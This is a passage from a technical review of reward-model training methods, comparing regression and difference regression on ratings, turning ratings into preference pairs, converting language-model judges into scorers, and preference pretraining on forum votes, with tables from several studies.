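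Regression compares the average of 100 good answers with the average of 100 bad ones, and estimates the one-point gap with a standard error of 0.14. Difference regression can estimate the gap only from the two mixed prompts, because the other 98 differences contain only rating error. Its standard error is 1.0, and it gets the order wrong about 16% of the time.

Adding an offset doesn't necessarily make difference regression the better method. If the offset has a standard deviation of three points but is unrelated to the quality of the answers, regression's standard error rises to 0.61 and it gets the order wrong about 5% of the time, which is still better than difference regression. This kind of offset adds variance, the error from having a limited sample, which more prompts will reduce. If the offset is instead linked to the kind of answer, as in the easy and hard prompts, it adds bias,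 which more data won't remove.

Subtracting one rating from another removes the prompt's average, so *k* ratings for a prompt give only *k* − 1 independent differences. This removes half of the independent values when each prompt has two answers, but less than 2% when each has 64. Losing the average doesn't matter if every prompt has the same mix of answers, but the average can be most of the evidence if the mix varies.

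### The error bounds

Lee and colleagues derive upper limits on the squared error of each method's predictions, after subtracting each prompt's average from both the predictions and the true rewards. Suppose there are *n* prompts with *k* answers each, and the model picks one function from a finite list. Leaving out constant factors, the limits are:

regression: ε + ((*F*² + *FR*)/*n* + σ²/(*nk*)) × *L*

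differences: (*F*²/*n* + (σ² + *FR*)/(*nk*)) × *L*

The misfit ε is the mean squared error between the absolute rewards and the function on the list that fits them best. *F* is the largest score any function on the list gives, *R* is the largest possible rating, σ² is the variance of the rating error, and *L* grows with the logarithm of the length of the list.

The limit for difference regression has no ε, because the offset that causes the misfit cancels. Its *FR* term also shrinks with the total number of answers, while the *FR* term for regression shrinks only with the number of prompts, *n*. A large offset makes *R* large without affecting *F*. If *R* is 10, *F* is 1 and each prompt has eight answers, the *FR* term is 10/*n* for regression and 1.25/*n* for difference regression. Both limits include an *F*²/*n* term, because extra answers to old prompts can't fully replace new prompts.

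Neither method always has the lower limit when the model is a linear function of fixed features, as when developers train only a score head. Regression's limit again includes the misfit and further terms caused by it. Without misfit, the features determine which limit is lower. In one example by Lee and colleagues, a single feature takes one value for most answers and another for a few. If the rarer kind makes up 1% of answers, one term in the limit has a multiplier of about 50 for differences and about 4 for regression. That term falls with the square of the number of answers, so the disadvantage of differences shrinks quickly as data grows. The result reverses in another of their examples, where a feature is rare across prompts instead of within them.

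Only the reversal example shows that one method fails where the other succeeds, because a lower limit on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is lower. The offset cancels only if it is the same for every answer. If labelers overrate long answers on some prompts, for instance, subtracting one rating from another doesn't remove that mistake. Lee and colleagues prove that without their assumption, every method has some cases in which the misfit makes it choose worse answers.

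### The simulated test

To test the trade-off, Lee and colleagues simulated 200 prompts with eight sampled answers each. One feature determines an answer's value, and the better setting of that feature depends on the prompt. For each prompt, most sampled answers share one setting, and the other appears with a fixed probability. An offset of 1 is as large as the part of the reward that depends on the answer.

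They then had each trained model choose the best answer to new prompts and measured its regret, the reward lost by not choosing the truly best one. The table gives regression's regret minus difference regression's, so a positive number means difference regression did better.

| Probability of the rarer setting | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
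| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

At 2%, only about 30 of the 200 prompts have answers of both kinds. With no offset, regression does slightly better than difference regression in all eight simulated problems. An offset a quarter the size of the signal is enough to erase that lead, and with an offset of 2, difference regression leads by about 60 times as much. On this evidence, difference regression is safer as long as some prompts have answers of both kinds. If none do, it can't learn the feature that matters and does much worse than regression, even with the largest offset.

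The bottom row shows how pessimistic the error limit for regression can be. With an offset of 2, the misfit is four times the mean square of the signal, but regression loses less than 0.005. Both settings are equally common on every prompt, so the offset is unrelated to the kind of answer and causes no bias.

In a second simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the 2% probability, removed the offset, and made the value depend on a different feature that varied freely within each prompt. Both methods had a regret of 0.0003. Whether difference regression works therefore depends on whether the answers to a prompt vary in the feature that determines the value, not on how varied they look overall.

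Instead of choosing one loss in advance, a developer can train on a weighted mix of the two. Lee and colleagues tried this, picking the weight whose model best predicted rating differences on held-out prompts. The mix did about as well as the better single method whenever the rarer setting appeared in the data. It did worse when that setting never appeared (0%), because held-out rating differences can't be used to detect the effect of a feature that never differs within a prompt.

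### The test on language model features

Lee and colleagues next took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including HelpSteer2 and collections of maths and coding problems, and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate 1,000 answers to each. They represented each answer by the average of the model's final hidden states, a vector of 3,072 numbers, and trained only a linear scorer on top. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings in separate runs. Each scorer was trained on 800 prompts and then picked one of the 1,000 answers for each of the remaining 200 prompts.

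With 64 or more rated answers per training prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret with all three reward models. At 512 answers, its regret was 9.7% lower with ratings from a Skywork model built on Llama, 13.0% lower with one built on Qwen3, and 24.0% lower with ArmoRM. The experiment used five random splits of the prompts, and both methods used the same answers in each split.

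These are far more answers per prompt than human-labelled datasets have. Rating 64 answers to each of HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 prompts would take about 640,000 ratings. With two answers per prompt, the scorer in this experiment would have 1,600 ratings, or 800 differences, for its 3,072 weights. The result is most relevant to developers who get their ratings from a reward model or an automatic checker, because they could rate 64 or more answers per prompt.

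Ratings from reward models probably also have larger offsets than human ones. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, it was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, an older dataset with four answers per prompt, it was 45% to 65% for the reward models and 26% for people. Difference regression therefore has much larger offsets to remove when reward models provide the labels than when people do.

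The pairwise loss alone doesn't seem to explain those offsets. It leaves them arbitrary, and both Skywork models learned from it, but difference regression had its largest advantage with ArmoRM, which learned from ratings. On HelpSteer2, 81% of the variation in ArmoRM's usual combined score is between prompts, an unusually large share. This could explain the result if Lee and colleagues used that score. Three reward models are too few to establish the pattern.

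### Two answers per prompt and full fine-tuning

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the test closest to ordinary practice, fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3 models on human ratings. Their full regression loss has two parts, one for the differences between a prompt's answers and one for the prompt's average. Difference regression uses only the first part.

With four answers per prompt from HelpSteer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked 76.1% of test pairs correctly when trained on differences alone and 75.3% with the full loss. Training on differences alone gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model the same 0.8-point advantage. With two answers per prompt from HelpSteer2, the larger model scored 65.0% on differences alone and 68.1% with the full loss. The theory predicts that the full loss will do better on HelpSteer2, because its ratings have almost no offset to remove and subtraction discards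 half of the numbers. The result is also consistent with the comparisons on HelpSteer2 in which regression matched or beat ranking.

However, the two datasets differ in their raters, their answers and the number of answers per prompt. The models trained on differences also used settings tuned for full regression. In another HelpSteer2 run, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shuffled the averages among the prompts, so the second part of the loss had the wrong targets. That model scored 66.4%, 1.4 points above the model with no targets for the average. Nearly half of the 3.1-point gap therefore can't come from useful information in the averages. That part may come from a side effect of training on absolute targets or from variation between runs.

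The prompt's average is a nuisance when choosing among answers to one prompt, but it is useful when choosing across prompts. When the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer were used to select the top 30% of answers from all prompts combined, the model trained with the full loss selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the model trained on differences did. The model trained on differences was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, but its training did not teach it which prompts had better answers overall.

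Fine-tuning also weakens the case for differences by letting the network learn features that predict the offset. Frozen features may leave much of it unexplained. For three reward models trained with the pairwise loss, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a linear function of a language model's frozen hidden states predicted only 11% to 40% of the variation in average scores between new prompts. Each average covered just two answers, so some of the unexplained variation is chance. A fully trained network could presumably predict more of the offset, and the part it predicts would no longer count as misfit.

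### The logistic loss

The theory covers squared errors on rating gaps, but most reward models use the logistic pairwise loss. The offset also cancels in that loss, so the bias argument should still apply. The variance argument may not, because the pairwise loss doesn't use the size of each preference and its gradient shrinks on pairs the model already ranks confidently. Lee and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

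*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) partly links the two losses by arguing that if a model's scores are close to the true ones on average, the gaps between them are too, so the model will have a low pairwise loss on new pairs. The reverse doesn't hold, because the pairwise loss ignores any offset in the scores. The result is therefore of little help for data with a large offset, where the choice of loss matters most.

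Direct tests don't settle the matter. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned full regression and the pairwise loss separately on the HelpSteer2 pairs, the two 1.7-billion-parameter models ranked 74.5% and 74.8% of held-out pairs correctly, respectively.

Lee and colleagues also tried the logistic loss in a test where a scorer guided a search for solutions to competition maths problems. The labels were estimates of how often each step led to a correct answer. With a linear scorer on frozen features, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems after pairwise training and 15 after regression. With a small neural network as the scorer, it solved 13 after pairwise training and 10 after regression. They count this as additional evidence for comparisons, but each result comes from one search run, and the standard error of a single score is more than three problems.

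## Converting ratings into pairs and language models into scorers

Developers can convert ratings into preference pairs to use the pairwise loss, but doing so discards information. They can also convert a language model that writes verdicts into a reward model that outputs a number. The purpose of this second conversion is to keep what the model has already learned.

### Turning ratings into pairs

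Two answers to the same prompt form a pair if their ratings differ, and the higher-rated answer becomes the preferred one. UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023, is a common source of such pairs. It contains four answers to each prompt, all rated by GPT-4. If the ratings are 5, 4, 4 and 2, five of the six possible combinations form pairs, and the sixth is a tie.

Ratings of 5 and 4 produce the same label as ratings of 2 and 1, although one pair contains two good answers and the other two bad ones. A developer can keep the size of the difference as a margin or a weight, but the pairwise loss doesn't depend on how high the two ratings are. Equal ratings produce no pair, so conversion loses the preferences that HelpSteer2's annotators had between equally rated answers. Most of these were probably slight, since 93% of the strong preferences were between answers whose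 ratings differed by 3 or 4.

Conversion can also put a pair in the wrong order. Suppose answer A is truly one point better than answer B, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. B then gets the higher rating about 24% of the time. Averaging three people's ratings of each answer lowers that to 11%.

Values estimated by search have the same problem. To label a step in a maths solution, a developer can have a model finish the solution several times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If two steps each lead to the right answer half the time, eight attempts from each will give different counts 80% of the time, and each difference becomes a label that reflects only chance. Requiring a difference of at least four successes cuts these false labels to about 8% of such pairs, but it also discards many real differences.

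Ratings and comparisons also disagree for reasons other than random error. Wang and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers one at a time apply different expectations from people who rank them. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats by having two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, predict how specific people would react to news posts. The models either rated each reaction from 1 to 7 or compared two reactions at a time. Shi and colleagues built a scale from the comparisons and checked how often each method ordered the reactions as the people's own ratings did.

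The comparisons beat the ratings by 1.6 to 4.2 points in five of six tests and tied in the sixth. Part of that lead comes from finer resolution, because a seven-point scale produces many equal ratings, and each equal pair earned only half credit. The comparison scale also drew on at least 60 comparisons for each reaction, against one direct rating. The result is therefore better evidence for the whole comparison procedure, which requires far more judgments, than for a single comparison over two ratings.

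Poor labels can hurt a reward model whether they started as ratings or as direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on UltraFeedback, scored below 55% on the Chat-Hard category of RewardBench, barely better than guessing. The model did just as badly when trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers directly, so converting ratings into pairs doesn't alone explain the failure.

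### The test on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and human preferences between pairs for the same answers, so they could compare pairs derived from the ratings with pairs people had labelled directly. They did one training run on each kind of pair, starting both from their helpfulness regression model and using the scaled pairwise loss.

| Training after regression | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
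|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Pairs derived from ratings | 92.9 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| Purpose-collected pairs | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the direct preferences contain information that the ratings lack. The middle row shows only that converted ratings add nothing for a model already trained on those ratings. Its scores match those of the starting model in three of the four categories, so the extra training seems to have changed the model very little. This is expected because the regression model had already learned from the ratings that produced these pairs. It would rank most of the pairs correctly from the start, and correctly ranked pairs produce small gradients. The row doesn't show how well converted ratings would train a reward model from the base model, and Wang and colleagues give no scores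 for their early experiments of that kind.

The 0.8-point lead of the purpose-collected pairs is also small enough to be sampling error, and it depends on filtering. When the widely disputed tasks are included, their score falls to 92.7, slightly below that of the converted pairs. Having several people compare the answers and dropping the pairs they dispute may matter more than collecting the labels as comparisons.

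Stronger evidence against conversion comes from an experiment without a reward model. Wang and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each set of pairs, with the same search over settings. This model had not been trained on the ratings before. On Arena Hard it scored 52.8 with the purpose-collected pairs and 47.7 with the converted ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test in which a language model compares answers, the scores were 40.4 and 32.6, a difference of more than three standard errors. After training on the converted pairs, the model scored lower on both tests than it had before training. A reward model trained on them from scratch might also do worse, but policies and reward models learn differently enough that this would need its own experiment.

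### How a judge becomes a scorer

A language model that writes verdicts already computes something close to a score. Suppose a judge reads one answer and then writes "good" or "bad". Its last layer gives each word a value by multiplying that word's list of weights, *u*, with the last hidden state *h*. The log of the odds that it writes "good" rather than "bad" is then

log (P(good) / P(bad)) = (*u*(good) − *u*(bad)) · *h*

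A score head computes *w* · *h* + *b*, so setting *w* to the difference between the two lists of weights and *b* to zero turns the judge into a scorer that evaluates every answer the same way. Pairwise training can start from this scorer. Developers can also compute a score from the probabilities of several digits, or keep only the network beneath the word layer and add a score head with random weights.

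Converting a pairwise judge is less direct, because much of what it learned about spotting differences between two answers may not help a model that sees only one. The two recipes below avoid this problem because their models judge one item at a time both before and after conversion.

### SubJudge

Shi and colleagues trained SubJudge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, to predict how strongly a particular person would react to something. In PluriHarms, one of their two datasets, 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI assistant for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. SubJudge reads a request and a description of the person whose reaction it is predicting.

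Five language models compared requests and people in pairs, and Shi and colleagues converted the 195,160 majority verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Training then converted the ratings back into pairs. This allows any two items in a batch to form a pair, even if no judge compared them. A batch of 16 items needs 16 scores and provides up to 120 pairs.

Training has two stages. In the digit stage, Shi and colleagues rescale the Elo ratings to a range of 0 to 9, round them, and train the model to write the digit as its first token. They added this stage because a model without this training tends to open with a word such as "Based", which contains no score.

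In the pairwise stage, the model's score is the average digit, weighted by probability:

*s* = Σₖ *k* × P(digit *k*)

where the ten probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives one item a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, the score is 6.4. An item with chances of 90% and 10% scores 6.1. Both would come out as 6 in writing, but the score gap is 0.3 and the pairwise loss is 0.55 if the higher-scoring item should win. A small penalty keeps the scores near the middle of the scale.

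The scores must stay between 0 and 9, so the model can't keep lowering its loss by doubling them, as an ordinary reward model can. That may be one reason this model could train for several epochs. Another could be that Shi and colleagues used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

They tested each stage separately. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, both for predictions tailored to each person and for one shared prediction per request.

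| Training | Error, tailored | Error, shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.296 |
| Digits only | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Pairwise loss only | 0.179 | 0.244 |
| Digits, then pairwise loss | 0.166 | 0.228 |

This is close to a matched-data control because the digits are a coarser version of the ratings that supply the pairs. For tailored predictions, the digit stage lowered the error of pairwise training by 0.013, or about two standard errors, treating the two results as independent. Both models made predictions for the same 100 people, so a paired test could be more conclusive. But each row comes from one training run.

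The comparison has a weakness in the amount of training. Shi and colleagues describe a pairwise-only run that skips the digit stage, and its best checkpoint was its last, after six epochs. It may still have been improving. The two-stage model did best after four pairwise epochs, which with the two digit epochs also makes six passes through the data. But the digit stage used smaller batches and a learning rate three times as high, so the two-stage model had received about twice as many updates. A pairwise-only run with a higher learning rate might close some of the gap. (The pairwise-only run also seems to have used a slightly different panel of judges, but changing the panel in that way altered the error by only 0.002 in another test.)

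It also isn't clear that the digit stage improved the ranking. The table shows how close the predictions come to people's ratings, but the pairwise loss trains only the order of the scores and gives them no absolute targets. A model could rank every item perfectly and still have a large error if its scores were too bunched or too spread out. Digit training would help correct the spread, but the spread doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to choose the best of several answers.

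The experiment also does not test a new score head, because SubJudge reads its score from the original word layer with or without the digit stage. The result supports a digit-based warm start for predicting personal ratings, but not the broader claim that turning a judge into a reward model beats direct training.

### RecGPT-V2

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more literal conversion, used for the recommendation system of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The developers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge product tags and written explanations. The judge assesses each one on several criteria, such as relevance and factual accuracy, and then grades it as superior, average or bad. Running all these steps during reinforcement learning took a lot of computation, and three grades gave the policy little detail to learn from. The developers therefore copied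 the judge's weights into a reward model, replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score, and used a sigmoid to keep the score between 0 and 1.

The reward model then trained on groups of outputs for the same user and context. For a superior output *y*, the loss is

loss = −log (exp(*r*(*y*)) / (exp(*r*(*y*)) + Σ exp(*r*(worse))))

where the sum covers every average or bad output in the group. Average outputs have a similar loss against the bad ones. Two outputs with the same grade never compete, so equal grades yield no comparison here either.

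When there is only one worse output, this is the ordinary pairwise loss applied to the squeezed scores. The largest possible gap is 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.31, and the model can't predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. Squeezing the scores prevents extreme values, but it also limits how far the model can separate a clear preference from a slight one.

The report compares the loss over groups with training on each output separately, using results from the recommender after reinforcement learning. Among the top 30 predicted tags, the share of hits was 32.6% with the group loss and 31.2% with separate training. Human reviewers accepted 40.7% of explanations with the group loss and 37.6% with separate training. The starting weights were the same in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether starting from the judge helped.

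On explanations, judge training raised the model's accuracy at identifying superior outputs from 28% to 70%. But the reward model could learn much of what the judge learned without starting from the judge's weights, because the judge also supplies the reward model's training labels. The missing control would start from the original Qwen model, add the same score head, and train on the same graded groups. If it did as well, copying the judge's weights would be unnecessary, although the developers would still need the judge to produce labels.

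### Other tests of judge training

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, compare the training stages of a pairwise judge that is not converted into a scorer. They trained Qwen2.5-32B to write reasoned verdicts by imitating GPT-4o, then used Direct Preference Optimization to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones. The two stages together scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 87.7 for imitation alone and 91.8 for preference optimization alone. The 0.9-point gain from adding imitation could be sampling error. It could also come from the two-stage run's 20,000 additional training examples, or from its starting model, which was the base version of Qwen rather than the instruction-tuned version used in the run without imitation.

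In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor examine a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that their company, FuturixAI, had converted with a trained output head. The converted model reads a question about an answer, such as whether it is correct, and outputs a probability for each option. The control is the same Qwen model without the conversion, which picks an option letter through its word layer. Both models get the same prompt and the same small set of labels for adjusting their probabilities. When the models judged answers from a policy in training, the converted one's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the control. The converted model was also better at finding the first wrong step in maths solutions.

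These differences are large, but the converted model was also trained on general decision-making data that was missing from the control's training, so the gain may come from that data rather than from the new head. Neither model was trained with the pairwise loss.

None of these four studies compares a converted judge with direct pairwise training from the same base model on the same pairs.

### What a warm start could supply

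The most valuable thing a judge could pass on is better features, meaning hidden states from which a simple function can predict quality. To check whether a judge has them, a developer can freeze the base model and the judge, fit the same kind of linear score head to each with the pairwise loss, and compare the two on held-out pairs. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a related method, saving hidden states and fitting several heads to the same labels. If the judge did better, that would show its features are better, but the advantage might not last, because training the base model directly on pairs also changes its features and may make them equally good, especially when pairs are plentiful.

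A developer can also build the score head from a judge's word layer, so that the head doesn't start at random. Without a judge, the developer can get a good starting head by freezing the base model and training only the head on the preference pairs. This takes little compute, because the frozen hidden states need computing only once. The developer then unfreezes the rest of the network and continues training. If the resulting reward model matches the converted judge, the judge stage contributed only a good starting head. RecGPT-V2 can't have gained a better starting head from its judge, because it discarded the judge's word layer.

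Finally, a warm start could make early training less noisy. In the egg example, the gradient on answer A's hidden state is −0.31 times the head's weights *w*. When *w* is random, the first updates push the hidden states in a direction unrelated to quality, which can damage useful features before the head has learned anything. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for starting from their regression model, noting that the loss is otherwise high at the beginning. Their pairwise runs were so short that a bad start could take up much of the training.

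A slower increase in the learning rate should reduce the same noise without a judge. Repeating direct training with several randomly initialized heads would show how much the starting weights matter. If a warm start mainly prevents unlucky runs, it should raise the average score and narrow the spread without improving the best run much. That effect is most plausible for small datasets, such as the one on which two Falcon models learned almost nothing from the pairwise loss.

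All of these tests need a judge trained only on the preference pairs available to the direct run. Judges usually also train on written explanations, often from a stronger model such as GPT-4o, which are extra data. Both routes should also get the same number of updates and the same learning-rate search. Even then, a judge may be a poor starting point, since Wang and colleagues' pairwise judges ranked answers less accurately than any of their reward models.

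## Earlier training stages: instruction tuning and preference pretraining

Most developers start by downloading an ordinary language model, rather than converting a judge, and train it directly on preferences. What that model has already learned can matter more than anything they do next.

Ahrabian and colleagues measured this by training reward models from six versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same small dataset. The raw version has had only language model pretraining. Meta's Instruct version and Hermes 3, from another developer, are finished chat models. The other three come from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of later training: instruction tuning, Direct Preference Optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

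| Base model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Tülu 3, after instruction tuning | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3, after preference optimization | 81.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tülu 3, final | 80.2 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
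| Hermes 3 | 81.1 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 |

Instruction tuning adds 11.3 points on RewardBench, and more than four-fifths of that comes from Chat-Hard and Safety. The Safety gain almost certainly comes from the base model, since HelpSteer2 has no unsafe content. Chat hardly changes, since even the raw model scores 93.9.

The overall scores are close to the same study's average for models of this size trained with regression, and far above its average for those trained with the pairwise loss, so these runs probably used regression. The gain could be larger or smaller with the pairwise loss.

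Ahrabian and colleagues report that the alignment steps after instruction tuning lower accuracy by 3 to 5%. These are relative drops, equal to 2.6 and 4.0 percentage points. At these accuracies, a gap of about 2 points is hard to attribute to sampling error, so the drops are probably real for Tülu 3. It is much less clear whether other models behave the same way. Meta also trained its Instruct version on preferences, and that model scores only a point below the instruction-tuned Tülu checkpoint.

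The fall in the Reasoning score is odd, because Tülu's last stage was meant to improve maths. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest the score fell because only 31% of the Reasoning pairs are about maths and the rest are about code. But RewardBench's standard scoring gives maths half the weight in that category, so if they used it, their explanation is much weaker. They call for further investigation.

Much of a reward model's score seems to be determined before its own training starts. Across the 40 chat models, a formula with five inputs (two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters) predicted RewardBench scores with an average error of 3.2%. Adding estimates of what text each model had seen in pretraining lowered the error to 1.7%, though with only 40 models, some of that improvement may come from overfitting. Replacing a Llama model with the best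 model of similar size raised scores by 3 to 14%.

A "single" pairwise run from an instruction-tuned model therefore already includes a stage that added about ten points in this test, more than almost any change of loss has achieved. A paper that started its long pipeline from an instruction-tuned model and its baseline from a raw one would mostly be measuring the difference between the starting models. Instruction tuning also uses a great deal of extra data, but a developer who downloads the tuned model doesn't have to collect it.

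### Forum votes as preference data

Askell and colleagues introduced preference pretraining in 2021 and tested it on seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned.

Most of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes scores 6 and an unaccepted answer with 3 upvotes scores 2, so the two form a pair. Answers with 28 and 33 upvotes both score 5, so they don't form a pair. This method produced 5.8 million pairs. Reddit supplied another 1.1 million, each made of two comment threads that differ only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better. In the 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs, the worse text is a passage with suspected vandalism,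 and the better text is the same passage after an editor removed the suspected vandalism.

Askell and colleagues trained the models for one pass over the 8.3 million original pairs, in a reworked format. They then fine-tuned the models on seven smaller datasets: the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a story (HellaSwag), and five sets of ethical judgments. Only the summary comparisons resemble the data developers normally use for reward models.

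With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining clearly raised accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, most of the benefit came with fewer than about 10,000 pairs, although its final accuracy was often higher too.

When Askell and colleagues used only the pairwise loss for preference pretraining, the model did better than one that had skipped this stage if both were fine-tuned on very few pairs, but worse if they were fine-tuned on more. They suspect that a model trained on this loss alone tends to learn trivial features, such as length or common words, that don't carry over to other data. Adding next-token prediction on the better text of each pair fixed the problem.

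Next-token prediction without the pairwise loss did about as well as skipping the extra stage. Training on more good forum answers therefore wasn't enough to produce the gain, and the votes had to be included. But the baseline had no votes, so this isn't a matched-data control.

### Good-or-bad labels and ranked pairs

Pretraining worked best when the model compared two copies of the same forum answer, one with the word "good" in front and one with "bad", rather than two different answers. If answer A got more votes than answer B, Askell and colleagues built one comparison in which A labelled good should score higher than A labelled bad, and another in which B labelled bad should score higher than B labelled good.

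Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so the loss never compares A with B. It trains the features that separate good text from bad but doesn't teach the model a ranking of the answers. On average, models pretrained this way were 5 points more accurate than models pretrained on ranked pairs when both had 500 fine-tuning pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000. The difference varied a lot between datasets.

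The result surprised some of the researchers, since reward models exist to rank things. Their explanation is that a ranking learned from one dataset can be wrong for the next, and fine-tuning then has to undo it. They tested this with 676 meaningless two-letter symbols in a random order. A model first learned a version of the order with some symbols swapped, then trained on the correct one. The more swaps, the more slowly it learned the correct order, and beyond a certain number it learned more slowly than a model with no pretraining. Pretraining that only sorted the symbols into a good half and a bad half helped about as much as pretraining on an order with 40 random swaps.

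Preference pretraining can therefore do harm if the rankings in its data differ greatly from those in the target data. Matching rankings would be ideal, but a developer with millions of such pairs would have little need for the small target dataset. Good-or-bad labels are a compromise for the usual case, where nobody knows how well the two sets of rankings agree.

Another experiment replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model. This helped a good deal on HellaSwag and somewhat on summaries, but results on the ethics sets were mixed. Language models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries, but nothing in the ethics sets, so the model being trained may have learned the shortcut of recognising machine writing.

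### WorldPM and fifteen million pairs

Askell and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model on the same kind of data it had been fine-tuned on. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested preference pretraining much more widely in *WorldPM*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

The first step was to choose a data source. Trained on 800,000 pairs from a single website, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench with Stack Exchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Pairs from the maths section of Stack Exchange alone gave 83.3. None of these models was trained on comparisons by paid labelers, and votes on maths answers can hardly have taught much about refusals or small talk, so a good part of the models' ability must have come from the base model.

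For its main experiment, *WorldPM* trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs in a single pass, using the plain pairwise loss and no next-token prediction. It describes this as following the good-or-bad approach, but its pairs are two different answers ordered by votes, which Askell and colleagues called ranked data. Judging by the 2021 results, this combination should have performed poorly, but it worked.

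A likely reason is that the model relies less on shortcuts, such as favoring longer answers, once it has trained on enough data. Early in training, it correctly ranked 82% of the pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly constant while the second kept rising. Length influenced the scores less as data and model size grew.

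The benefits depended on the kind of test. On tests using answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that were off topic, the loss fell steadily for all three model sizes. On six tests with an answer key, such as maths, code and exam questions, the smallest model didn't improve on any. The middle-sized model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder tests. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

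At every model size, training on more forum data soon stopped improving results on subjective preferences and sometimes made them worse. The three subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by HelpSteer2's annotators and judgments by GPT-4. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because Arena voters and GPT-4 favour long, formatted answers, which the model no longer scored higher. A statistical correction for style put the largest model ahead of the middle one on two of the three tests. But more training still brought no improvement, so style can't be the whole explanation. People who vote on Stack Exchange may also want different things from people who rate chatbots.

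### Fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned both the forum-trained model and the same Qwen model without the forum training on three datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (800,000). The table gives RewardBench scores, corrected for style, and the average gain from preference pretraining across all 18 ranking tests and across the eight with an answer key.

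| Fine-tuning pairs | Model size | RewardBench without | RewardBench with | Gain, 18 tests | Gain, answer-key tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7 billion | 89.3 | 93.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 7,000 | 72 billion | 92.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 7 billion | 89.8 | 90.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 72 billion | 93.0 | 92.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 800,000 | 7 billion | 91.6 | 92.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 800,000 | 72 billion | 93.1 | 93.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

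On RewardBench, only the gains with 7,000 pairs exceed sampling error, and the gain at 72 billion parameters barely does. On the wider set of 18 tests, the benefit persists with more pairs. With 800,000 pairs, the smaller model still improved on 17 tests, which would rarely happen by chance, although most of the gains were small. The larger model improved on 11, only slightly more than half.

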